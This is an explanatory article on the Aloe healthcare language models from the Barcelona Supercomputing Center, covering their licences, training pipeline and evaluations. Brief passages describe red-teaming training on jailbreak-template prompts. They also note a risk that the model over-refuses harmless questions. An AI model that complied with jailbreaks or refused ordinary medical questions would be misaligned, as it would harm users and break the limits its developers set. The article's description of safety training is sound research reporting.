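# The Aloe healthcare language models and the Barcelona group that builds them

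## The group, its models and the licences they carry

Aloe is a family of AI language models for healthcare that answer medical questions, summarise clinical notes and do similar written work. The High Performance Artificial Intelligence group (HPAI) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) released the first Aloe model in 2024 and has published two more generations since, the latest of which also reads medical images. To make the models, HPAI takes models that technology companies have published, trains them further on medical material, and puts the results online for others to download.

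### The people, the money and the machines

BSC is Spain's national supercomputing centre, with more than 1,350 staff and over 50 research teams, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC Technologies Catalogue* (2026). HPAI dates from 2018 and belongs to the centre's Computer Sciences department. The centre says the group researches AI methods that need a supercomputer and applies them to social and scientific problems. Medicine is only part of this work, and HPAI-BSC's *Healthcare LLMs (Aloe family)* page appears on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alongside the group's collections on detecting synthetic content, designing chips and testing the safety of language models.

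Dario Garcia-Gasulla leads the group's research. The main account of Aloe is *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues, 2025). It credits three of its thirteen authors with most of the work: Garcia-Gasulla for leadership and writing, and Jordi Bayarri-Planas and Ashwin Kumar Gururajan for building the models and running the experiments. Adrian Tormos led the red teaming, the attempts to make a model misbehave.

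The funding is public. Five of the authors held fellowships from a Spanish government programme that draws on European Union recovery money, and the Catalan government's research agency gave the group a grant. The computers are also public: MareNostrum 5 at BSC, FinisTerrae III, and Leonardo, which the Italian consortium CINECA runs. According to its *Aloe Vera* page, EuroHPC JU, the European body that shares out supercomputer time, awarded Garcia-Gasulla 50,000 node hours on Leonardo between June 2024 and June 2025 to train an open model for medical images. Each node has four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training), so the award comes to about 200,000 GPU hours.

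### Why HPAI starts from other people's models

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A model's size is the number of weights, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. Its maker first trains it on a huge amount of general text to produce a base model. The base model contains much knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with another question. The maker then usually trains it on examples of requests and good answers, and publishes the resulting assistant as well. For Aloe's purposes, this assistant is the official instruct model.

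When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it. Such models are called "open weights", though the company may not have published the training data. A service such as GPT-4, by contrast, is available only through the company that owns it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples so that the existing weights change slightly.

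HPAI fine-tunes existing models because of the cost of training one from scratch, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate at tens of millions of dollars. Even a medical model would need massive amounts of non-medical text to learn language. Fine-tuning the group's largest text model took 96 GPUs for about 57 hours, not counting trial runs and the later training stages.

Although HPAI saves resources by building on an existing base model, it also inherits that model's knowledge, errors and licence. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge that a medical fine-tune competes mainly with the general models it came from, which are often already good at medicine. A high score for Aloe therefore means little until it is compared with the score of the official instruct model from the same base.

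### The case for open medical models

HPAI justifies its work on public-interest grounds. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues start from the premise that access to healthcare is a fundamental right. Language models could automate routine tasks, make staff training cheaper and bring medical information to more people. If only private companies own the good models, they argue, outside researchers cannot properly examine them and not everyone will share in the benefit. They conclude that open models, which they describe as examinable, tunable and free to use, have to keep up with closed ones. According to the Leonardo project, such a model could help most where clinical experts are scarce.

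The group has since argued more strongly for outside examination. *Aloe-Vision* (Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) calls for medical AI systems in which outsiders can inspect, test and improve every component, and criticises several rival projects for publishing a model but not the data mixture behind it. HPAI has a good record of releasing its own data. The 2025 paper states that the group shares all its training data, but in August 2026 the page for one of the models still listed the red-teaming data as "available soon".

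The public-interest case is strongest when it concerns inspection, because anyone who has the weights can rerun HPAI's tests or devise harsher ones, and publish the results without permission. It is weaker on access, because a free download does nothing for patients until an institution with the necessary hardware, staff and legal rights puts the model to use. Much of the case therefore depends on the licence.

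### Three generations

Aloe Alpha appeared in April 2024. The Alpha model listed on HPAI's page has 8 billion weights and is built on Meta's Llama 3, though Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also mention a base from the French company Mistral. HPAI designed Alpha mainly to answer multiple-choice medical questions.

Aloe Beta widened the range to twenty kinds of medical task and more than tripled the training data, to 1.8 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). It comes in four sizes. The 8B and 70B models are built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 7B and 72B models on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The file history of HPAI-BSC's *Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B* (2024) shows that Bayarri-Planas uploaded files on 30 October 2024. The 7B was out by December, and the paper followed in May 2025. The small versions matter particularly to hospitals. The 8B model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so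 a single well-equipped machine can run it without any patient's text leaving the building.

Aloe-Vision, the newest branch of the family, takes images such as X-rays and pathology slides along with text. The group presented it at a medical imaging conference in 2026. Its 7B and 72B models start from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-Instruct, which is already trained as an assistant. HPAI also offers a version with extra training against misleading captions and hints. Beta has no successor among the text models, and HPAI was still calling it the latest iteration in August 2026.

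### How the licences changed

A fine-tuned model carries two sets of terms, one from the maker of the starting model and one from HPAI for its own changes. Nobody can separate the two contributions afterwards, because every weight in the file mixes them, so a user has to comply with both sets. HPAI has switched its own terms back and forth.

| Model | Starting model | HPAI's terms early on | Latest dated terms |
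|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha 8B | Llama 3 | Non-commercial | Non-commercial (March 2026) |
| Beta 7B | Qwen 2.5 | Commercial use allowed (December 2024) | Non-commercial (June 2026, third-party listing) |
| Beta 8B | Llama 3.1 | Commercial use allowed (May 2025) | Non-commercial, research only (August 2026) |
| Beta 70B | Llama 3.1 | Commercial use allowed | Unclear since February 2025 |
| Beta 72B | Qwen 2.5 | Commercial use allowed, by HPAI's statement on Beta as a whole | Unclear since January 2025 |
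| Aloe-Vision 7B, 72B | Qwen2-VL-Instruct | Non-commercial, share-alike | No change known |

The evidence comes mostly from model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face. On the card for Aloe Alpha, HPAI placed its changes under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people copy and adapt a work if they give credit and do not use it commercially. HPAI then promoted Beta's looser terms in a banner on the Alpha card, which advertised a "License compatible with more uses".

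HPAI-BSC's December 2024 card for *Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B* listed two permissive licences, Apache 2.0 for Alibaba's base model and CC BY 4.0, which requires little more than credit, for HPAI's changes. The group declared the Beta models "compatible with commercial use". It used the same words for the Llama-based 8B in the version of the card on Hugging Face in May 2025, and an early card for the 70B, *Llama3.1-Aloe-70B-Beta*, referred to a "permissive CC-BY license". The May 2025 paper also calls the licence permissive and recommends the models for further specialisation for that reason.

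Within a year HPAI had reversed this. By August 2026 the model card for HPAI-BSC's *Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B* put the group's changes under CC BY-NC 4.0, "for non-commercial use, research purposes only". In June 2026 the model's repository showed that Garcia-Gasulla's account had added a new licence file five months earlier and that someone had revised the card at about the same time, which dates the switch to around the turn of 2025–26. The same account added a licence file to Alpha a few weeks later, in early 2026, though Alpha had been non-commercial from the start.

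The evidence for the 7B is second-hand. In June 2026, the *Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B* page on Mixpeek, a company that hosts AI models, listed the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0. Such listings normally copy their tags from Hugging Face, so the 7B's licence has probably changed too. It is unclear whether the 70B and 72B followed, and for anyone who plans to use them, the licence file in the repository is a more reliable guide than the 2025 paper. Aloe-Vision also has a non-commercial licence. According to HPAI-BSC's *Aloe-Vision-7B-AR* card, the group releases it for research under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which also requires people who share a modified version to use the same licence.

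HPAI gives no reason for the change, either on the 8B card or in the note attached to the new licence file.

### What a user may do

The licences restrict researchers least. A university team can download the 8B model, inspect it, fine-tune it and publish a modified version, provided that it credits HPAI and stays non-commercial. Alpha also inherits a restriction from the Llama 3 licence, which prohibits using the model or its output to improve a language model outside the Llama 3 family. Meta dropped this clause for Llama 3.1, as the side-by-side text in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows. Meta's acceptable use policy applies to Alpha and the Llama-based Beta models, as do additional commercial terms that depend on how many monthly users a company has.

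A company can no longer download the current 8B model and build it into a paid product. One that downloaded the model while HPAI offered it under CC BY 4.0 is in a better position, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for people who already hold a copy, though it would want proof of the download date. A company could also apply HPAI's published recipe to the original Qwen 2.5 7B, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

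Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that the licences on training data determine which licences a model can carry. They write that all their datasets have permissive licences, but their appendix has a question mark in place of a licence for seven datasets, which together supply about 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Datasets marked this way, including the group's own red-teaming set, supply 39 per cent of the examples in the later stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. About 419,000 other medical examples are answers that HPAI generated with Llama 3.1. The appendix lists these under Meta's licence, so even the Qwen-based models were trained partly on data that carries Meta's terms.

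The largest single source, which supplies nearly half of the fine-tuning examples, has a share-alike licence that permits commercial use and requires adaptations to permit it too. The law is unsettled on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. If it does, HPAI's non-commercial terms would conflict with that licence. The appendix gives a company's lawyers reason to be cautious, regardless of the terms in the model card.

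For a hospital, the non-commercial condition depends on how it uses the model, not on who owns the hospital. A hospital could run the 8B on its own machines in a study, for instance to compare the model's summaries of old records with those its doctors wrote. But on every Aloe text card in this history, HPAI rules out "clinical practice, medical diagnosis, or any other form of direct or indirect healthcare advice".

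The Beta cards also contain a sentence that fits badly with this ban: "In production, Aloe should always be used under the supervision of a human expert." Production means real use as opposed to testing, and it is hard to think of many real uses for a medical model that involve no healthcare advice, even indirectly, though clerical work such as sorting documents might qualify. On the Aloe-Vision card, HPAI similarly bars diagnosis, treatment and triage, then recommends keeping a qualified clinician involved in "any medically relevant use". The cautious reading is that supervision is a further condition on any use the ban still allows. Alpha's card has no advice about production. HPAI added it with Beta, when it was inviting commercial users, and left it on the 8B card after it had stopped inviting them.

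## How an Aloe model is trained

HPAI trained all four Aloe Beta models the same way. The group assembled a large set of medical examples, fine-tuned a base model on them, merged the result with the official instruct model, and trained the merged model to make good and safe answers more likely than bad ones. HPAI used the same stages for Aloe Alpha, but with much less text.

Test scores only partly explain the choice of base models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared nine models on medical multiple-choice questions, and Qwen 2.5 scored highest among both the small and the large models. Among the small models, Google's Gemma 2 9B beat Llama 3.1 8B by almost three points, but HPAI chose Llama, citing its general ability and wide availability.

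### Two million examples

The fine-tuning set holds about 2 million examples. About 1.2 million come from seventeen public medical datasets, HPAI generated another 420,000 with a language model, and 400,000 are not medical. The largest public source is MedS-Ins, a collection of medical instructions that supplies about 920,000 examples. HPAI used 75 of the collection's 122 tasks and left out those that overlapped with other sources, had licence restrictions or looked poor on a manual check.

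GPT-4 or ChatGPT generated about 225,000 of the public examples. Including HPAI's own additions, around four in ten of the medical examples are synthetic. Five of the twenty medical tasks make up 85 per cent of the medical data: exam questions with explanations, open questions, summaries, explanations of terms and diagnosis. Information extraction has only 1,118 examples.

The non-medical data guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses general skills while it trains on a narrow subject. About two thirds of it is ordinary instructions on subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The rest trains the model to call outside software tools and handle very long documents. Alpha was trained on eight medical examples for every general one, and Beta on about four.

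HPAI counted these proportions in examples, but a model learns from every word of an answer, so a page of reasoning affects the weights much more than a one-line reply. The group ran into this problem later, when Guasch-Martí and colleagues trained Aloe-Vision. Early runs showed biases linked to answer length even though the example counts were balanced, so they switched to counting the tokens in the answers and cut back the datasets with long reasoning. Beta was trained before this change, so its long exam explanations probably influenced training more than their share of the examples suggests.

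### Explanations written with the answer in view

A typical exam dataset gives a question, four options and the letter of the correct one. Training on the letters alone does little to teach a model to explain its answers, so HPAI had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's large assistant model, write out the reasoning for each question.

The prompt contains the question, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a short existing explanation. It tells the model to summarise the available information, discuss each option in turn, justify the choice and finish with the answer in a fixed format. Three worked examples come after the instructions. For datasets with no explanations, HPAI compared the model's final answer with the official one and regenerated the text until the two matched.

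Over 90% of the results come from PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and MedMCQA, a bank of medical entrance exam questions. Smaller sources include 10,178 questions from United States board exams and 6,600 from Spanish specialist exams of 2013 to 2017, which HPAI used in English translation. For PolyMed, a set of diagnostic cases, the model also had to write the question from the patient's details and the known diagnosis.

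Showing the model the official answer makes it very likely that each explanation reaches that answer, but it does not check the steps. The model can write a plausible argument for the answer it is given, and where that answer is wrong, it will argue for the error. Alpha's explanations came from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model that was also given the answers. Many of these questions come from the training portions of the same exam sets that HPAI later uses to test its models, so Aloe has been trained on the format of those tests even if the test questions themselves were not in its training data.

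### Cleaning the data

The examples then went through five steps:

- **Cleaning.** HPAI stripped out web addresses, email addresses and stray characters, and dropped examples that lacked a question or an answer. A handmade list caught "questions" such as "No abstract available" (1,436 examples) and "answers" such as "Erratum" (2,089).
- **Deduplication.** An algorithm called MinHash gives each text a compact fingerprint, so that software can find near-copies without comparing every pair word by word. HPAI removed single questions whose similarity passed 0.72 and conversations that passed 0.77.
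- **Decontamination.** A 34-billion-weight model, Nous-Hermes-2-Yi, looked for training examples that repeat test questions, and HPAI deleted everything it flagged. A language model can spot a reworded question that a search for shared phrases would miss.
- **Filtering.** A tool called DEITA scored each example for complexity and quality. HPAI multiplied the scores and threw away the bottom tenth.
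- **Templating.** HPAI wrote 110 instructions for sixteen kinds of task and put a random suitable one in front of each question that lacked its own, so that the model would not depend on one wording.

The filter removes some good text along with the bad. The discarded examples that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues print include an exam answer whose whole explanation is the number 2, but also a clear and sensible paragraph on elbow injuries.

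### Supervised fine-tuning

In this stage the model learns to predict the given answer to a request, one token at a time. Each update changes the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. The learning rate sets the size of the change, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each update.

| | 7B | 8B | 70B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
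| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 128 | 192 |
| GPUs | 32 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Running time (hours) | 15.3 | 17.1 | 79.1 | 56.8 |
| GPU hours | 490 | 548 | 5,064 | 5,455 |

All four models trained on sequences of up to about 16,000 tokens, twice Alpha's limit. The learning rate rose over the first 100 updates and then fell along a cosine curve.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say they trained models of every size for four epochs (complete passes through the data), but HPAI lists three on the model card for the 8B model. The card's figure of 544 GPU hours almost exactly matches the paper's, so both probably describe the same run and one of the epoch counts is a mistake.

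### Merging with the official assistant

HPAI fine-tunes the base model, so the result lacks whatever Meta or Alibaba added when training their own assistants. HPAI then merges its model with the official one, hoping to combine the medical knowledge from its own fine-tuning with the official model's general skill. The merged model is no larger than either original, and merging needs only one node of the supercomputer.

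The results for Alpha suggest how much merging matters. In HPAI's tests of each stage, the fine-tuned Llama 3 model averaged 65.2 per cent on medical questions, below the 68.9 per cent of Meta's official instruct model. Merging raised the average to 70.3 per cent, the biggest gain of any stage. The choice of models to merge may matter too. Alpha's Llama merge combined three models, including Meta's official one, whereas the parallel Mistral merge used two other assistants and gained only 0.4 points.

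HPAI considered several ways of merging and chose DARE-TIES, which combines two methods. Both work on the differences between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base model's. Aloe's fine-tuned model and the official one share a base, so each weight has two changes to compare.

DARE comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It deletes changes at random and enlarges the survivors:

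1. Choose a drop rate *p*, for example 0.5.
2. Set each change to zero with probability *p*.
3. Multiply the remaining changes by 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 in this example.

A change of 0.4 therefore has an even chance of becoming 0 or 0.8, and its average is still 0.4. The output of each layer of the network, which is computed from sums, also stays the same on average. Yu and colleagues found that they could delete 90 per cent of the changes, and sometimes 99, with little loss of ability. Without the rescaling, performance fell noticeably when 30 or 40 per cent were deleted. Deleting changes helps with merging because the two sets that remain conflict less often.

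Yu and colleagues found that DARE stops working when further pre-training on large amounts of raw text moves weights by about 0.03. Fine-tuning usually moves a weight by less than 0.002, and HPAI's recipe does not include further pre-training of this kind.

TIES then combines the changes where both models still alter the same weight. If the two changes have the same sign, it averages them. If the signs differ, it keeps the change that is larger in absolute value and discards the other, as *SimMerge* (2026) describes for two models. Suppose that after rescaling, Aloe's changes to two weights are (0.8, −0.4) and the official model's are (0.4, 1.2), and that both models count equally. The merged change is 0.6 for the first weight, the average of 0.8 and 0.4, and 1.2 for the second, because the signs differ and 1.2 is larger. The program adds these merged changes to the base weights. (Real changes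 are hundreds of times smaller.) Because the rule compares only size when the signs differ, it can discard a change that mattered for medicine if the official model's change to the same weight was larger.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe the first step differently, writing that DARE-TIES drops the changes "with the least magnitude". TIES trims this way when used alone, but the original DARE paper and the documentation for Arcee's *mergekit*, the software HPAI used, both specify random deletion. The group most likely ran the standard random version and misdescribed it.

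An Aloe model can also get the official model's skills without merging, by starting from an instruct model. Aloe-Vision does this, so HPAI needed only one supervised stage.

### Preference alignment

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on good answers. In the last stage, HPAI used prompts that each came with two answers, one preferable to the other. The older way to learn from such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call this method expensive and often unstable. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no scoring model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

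DPO starts from a standard assumption about preferences: the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a model trained to earn high scores without straying far from its starting point, the mathematics also works in reverse, so that anyone can recover an answer's score from how much more probable the training has made it. The formula for the score includes a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both answers share the prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a computer can minimise directly:

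$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
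- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training.
- $r(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$. It is above 0 if training has made the answer more probable and below 0 if less.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. HPAI used 0.1.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

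At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2, making that answer about seven times as probable as before, and lowers the rejected answer's to −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, which β scales to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss falls to about 0.47.

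The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though both answers, including the preferred one, have become less probable. DPO therefore teaches the model a ranking but does not guarantee that it will produce the preferred answer more often.

#### Two stages

HPAI ran DPO twice on the merged model. The first stage used 251,956 pairs. About 104,000 are medical, and GPT-4 rather than doctors ranked their answers. Another 141,000 reflect general preferences. Fewer than 7,000 concern safety, according to the paper's appendix.

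The group shuffled these pairs, split them into five chunks of about 50,000 and trained for one epoch on each chunk in turn. The learning rate was 0.0000002, a hundredth of the rate used to fine-tune the Llama models. The group used each pair once, as in one ordinary pass, but restarted training four times. It is unclear whether HPAI also replaced the reference model at each restart. If it did, the final model could have moved further from the merged one than the value of β suggests.

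HPAI also tried training on the whole set for several epochs, training on chunks of other sizes, and using Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a related method that needs no reference model. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that these alternatives overfitted, failed to generalise across datasets or scored worse, but they don't specify which problems each alternative had.

The second stage used only the 24,143 red-teaming pairs, for one epoch at half the learning rate. These pairs contain hostile requests, many of them inside jailbreak templates and many from HPAI's own Egida collection. The group considers protection against such attacks the most critical part of alignment, and used this data in a separate final stage to get the most out of it.

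Alpha's second stage used a broader mix of data. HPAI gave the model 1,198 adversarial prompts, used Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to pick out the unsafe answers, and paired those with refusals from GPT-4 Turbo. It then added HelpSteer, a general dataset about helpful answers, to balance refusals with ordinary replies. Beta's last stage includes no such general data, which raises the risk that the model will refuse harmless questions, though the very low learning rate limits how much one pass can change it. In Alpha's second stage, HPAI also trained only a small set of added weights, using a technique called QLoRA that needs less memory.

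### What the training cost

Training the four Beta models took about 15,800 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5. The machine's accelerated section has 4,480 GPUs, which together could in principle do this work in about three and a half hours. Supervised fine-tuning took nearly three quarters of the total and the red-teaming stage less than 3 per cent. The 72B model used 8,086 GPU hours, more than the other three together. The 7B model needed only 590, so a university group with a few dozen GPUs could repeat its training in a day.

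Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues estimate the emissions at 1,772 kilograms of CO2, which they compare to ten one-way economy flights from Zurich to London. They assumed a fixed power draw, which works out at about 709 watts per GPU, and multiplied the energy by the 2023 average for Spanish electricity, 158 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. The paper mistakenly lists the same 61.4 kilograms for fine-tuning the 7B model as for the 8B, although the 7B's figures multiply to 54.8. Correcting this lowers the total by less than 7 kilograms. There is a larger discrepancy for the 8B model, for which HPAI's model card gives 34 kilograms but the paper's figures add up to 73.

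The estimate of 15,800 GPU hours for Beta covers only the eight final runs, two for each model, with both DPO stages counted as one. It leaves out trial runs, abandoned alignment experiments and the generation of 420,000 explanations with a 70-billion-parameter model. For Alpha, HPAI reported 7,000 GPU hours, over ten times what the Beta 8B took. Alpha's figure may well include experiments that Beta's omits, in which case developing Beta took far more GPU hours than the estimate.

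## Medical ability: exams, written tasks, doctors' choices and outside use

Most of the evidence on Aloe's medical ability comes from HPAI, which compared its models with the official instruct models built on the same base models. On multiple-choice exams, the Qwen-based Aloe models beat Alibaba's by two to three points, while the Llama-based ones roughly tied with Meta's. On written tasks, Aloe lost more comparisons than it won, and doctors showed no clear preference.

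### Exam questions

The main results are averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions. *Pareto-Optimized Open-Source LLMs for Healthcare via Context Retrieval* (2024), HPAI's study of retrieval methods, gives their sizes: 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam (MedQA), 4,183 from Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA), 1,089 medical questions from the general test MMLU, and 5,621 from CareQA. HPAI built CareQA from recent Spanish exams for specialist health training because the older sets have circulated for years and their answers may be in models' training data.

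| Average accuracy (%) | 7B (Qwen) | 8B (Llama) | 70B (Llama) | 72B (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.7 | 64.1 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Official instruct model | 67.0 | 67.2 | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| Aloe Beta | 70.4 | 67.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Aloe Beta with Medprompt | 76.9 | 77.5 | 84.8 | 85.7 |

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that Aloe's gains over Meta's Llama instruct models are small because Meta trained those models thoroughly, possibly on medical data. Their base-model scores fit this explanation, since Meta's instruct models score more than three points above their bases, while Alibaba's score slightly below theirs. Measured from the base, Aloe's gain is larger on Llama (3.8 and 3.5 points) than on Qwen (1.7 and 1.6), though part of the Llama gain comes from Meta's training, because HPAI merged Meta's instruct models into those versions. About half of the 7B Aloe model's lead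 over Alibaba's instruct model comes from the instruct model scoring below its own base.

The journal version of the paper, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026, adds error margins, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report no gain for the Llama-based models that exceeds them. Aloe 70B tied with Meta's model on MedQA and MedMCQA, scored one point higher on MMLU and scored half a point lower on CareQA. CareQA has five times as many questions as MMLU, so Aloe 70B answered about 19 fewer of the roughly 12,000 questions correctly than Meta's model did. Its average score is higher only because each exam counts equally.

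The Qwen gains are more solid, but they vary by exam. The largest are on MedMCQA, at 6.1 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 72B. HPAI had trained Aloe on about 182,000 explanations of questions from that exam's training set. On CareQA the gains are 2.4 and 1.3 points. CareQA is probably the better guide to performance on new questions, although HPAI also trained Aloe on older Spanish exams in the same style.

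HPAI also used a Llama model to sort the questions into 17 medical fields. Aloe 72B came top or joint top in 13 of them, with scores from 71 per cent in surgery to 92 per cent in allergy. The results do not include the number of questions in each field, so any small difference between fields means little.

An exam score measures whether a model can pick the right answer from a short list. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues accept that this is "hardly representative" of the ability to write freely about medicine, so they also ran other tests.

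### Medprompt and the comparison with GPT-4

Medprompt raises exam scores without changing the model's weights. HPAI's version handles each question as follows:

1. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five most similar questions in a database of 192,084 solved ones.
2. The five questions go into the prompt with their worked solutions, and the model reasons step by step towards its own answer.
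3. The software repeats this 20 times and shuffles the answer options, so that a habit of favouring option A, for example, cancels out.
4. The most common answer wins.

Medprompt raises the 72B model's score from 82.5 to 85.7 per cent and the 8B's from 67.9 to 77.5. The small models gain most, perhaps partly because the far larger Llama 3.1 70B wrote the worked solutions in the database. HPAI took the database questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA, so, as one would expect, the 8B gains more on MedQA (16 points) than on CareQA (less than 5). A hospital's questions are unlikely to have such close matches in the database, and the model would have to generate 20 long responses for each answer. The paper gives no Medprompt scores for the official instruct models, so the gain is not evidence that Aloe's own training helped.

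HPAI bases its claims about matching closed models on these scores. Without Medprompt, Aloe 72B beats OpenAI's GPT-4 on MedMCQA and MMLU and scores slightly lower on MedQA. When both models use Medprompt, GPT-4 leads on all three by between 1.3 and 4.3 points. Yet on the 8B model's card, HPAI states that the 70B and 72B with retrieval outperform GPT-4 and Google's MedPalm-2. For GPT-4, this is true only if Aloe gets extra help and GPT-4 does not.

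Even the fairer comparison is approximate, because HPAI copied the two closed models' scores from their developers' papers and the Medprompt paper instead of running the models itself. The prompts and scoring in those papers may have differed from HPAI's. Neither model has a CareQA score. Both models date from 2023, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

### Written tasks

HPAI tested the models on twelve further datasets, covering tasks such as writing clinical notes, answering patients' questions and summarising records. Three have questions with a single right answer and are scored on accuracy. For the other nine, HPAI used ROUGE-1, which counts the words that the model's text shares with a reference text. If the reference is "patient denies chest pain" and the model writes "patient reports chest pain", three of the four words match and the score is 75 out of 100, although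 the meaning is reversed. A correct answer in different words can score close to zero.

By these measures, Aloe beat the official instruct model in 17 of 48 comparisons (four models on twelve datasets), lost 30 and tied one. The 72B Aloe model scored 26.9 against the instruct model's 17.3 on ACI-Bench, a test of turning conversations into clinical notes, but 14.3 against 16.9 on summaries of hospital records. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call the results inconsistent and conclude that Aloe's training did not significantly change the models' ability to produce coherent text. That conclusion is fair given how crude the measures are, but the results don't suggest an improvement.

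Three of the twelve datasets are also in Aloe's training list: MedText (1,375 examples), MTS-Dialog (646) and ACI-Bench (18). The description of the written tests does not specify which portion of each dataset HPAI used, so some test examples may also be in the training data despite HPAI's decontamination step. Aloe won eight of its twelve comparisons on these three datasets and nine of 36 on the rest. Training on notes in the same style could produce this pattern even if no test examples were in the training data.

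On six of the datasets HPAI also measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the reference text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the reference and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to word $i$. A model that gives every word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower scores are better, but the model writes nothing in this test, so a good score does not show that its own answers would be correct.

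Aloe did better here, with a lower perplexity than the official model in 16 of 24 comparisons. The 72B's perplexity was lower in all six of its comparisons, but the 70B's was higher than that of Meta's model in all six. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues write that fine-tuned models improve on their baselines by this measure, but this is true of only three of the four Aloe models.

### Doctors' choices

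For the human test, HPAI collected 669 health questions from the Reddit forum HealthAdvice in November 2024. The two largest Aloe models and the two matching official models answered all of them. Doctors saw one question at a time with two unlabelled answers and chose the better answer based on accuracy, clarity and relevance. HPAI recruited them through a mailing list of 13,000 physicians registered in Spain. Forty-nine took part and made 695 choices.

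None of the six possible pairings of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the abstract of the 2025 preprint that the Aloe models "are often preferred by healthcare professionals". This is literally true but misleading, because in a two-way choice between similar models, each will "often" be preferred. The 2026 journal abstract omits the phrase.

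The study was probably too small to detect a modest preference, such as doctors choosing Aloe 55 per cent of the time. If the choices were split evenly among the pairings, each pairing would have about 116, and a model would have to win roughly 60 per cent of them to reach significance. Every doctor also saw the questions in the same order and judged 14 on average, so most of the 669 questions went unjudged unless a few doctors judged hundreds.

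Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that the questions were easy for all four models and that the doctors' choices reflected personal taste. In the preprint they also infer that general models can give reliable advice on simple primary-care questions. The study can't support this, because the doctors chose between answers and did not rate either for safety or correctness. Two equally bad answers would also produce an even split. HPAI kept no record of the doctors' specialties or experience, and the design left little scope to check whether doctors agreed with each other.

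### Images

There is stronger evidence that Aloe-Vision improves on its starting model, at least in the large version. Guasch-Martí and colleagues found that the 72B beat Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B on all ten benchmark scores they compared. The 7B improved on most medical image tests but did worse on both text exams and on MMMU, a general image test, where its score dropped from 50.2 to 44.4 per cent. The abstract's claim of significant gains "without compromising general capabilities" therefore fits only the 72B.

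The group built CareQA-Vision to avoid leaked answers here too. It contains 301 questions with images, translated into English from the Spanish medical and nursing exams of 2020 to 2024. On the 165 multiple-choice questions, Aloe-Vision 72B scored 77.6 per cent, compared with 72.7 for Qwen2-VL and 80.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That is eight more correct answers than Qwen2-VL and five fewer than GPT-5.2.

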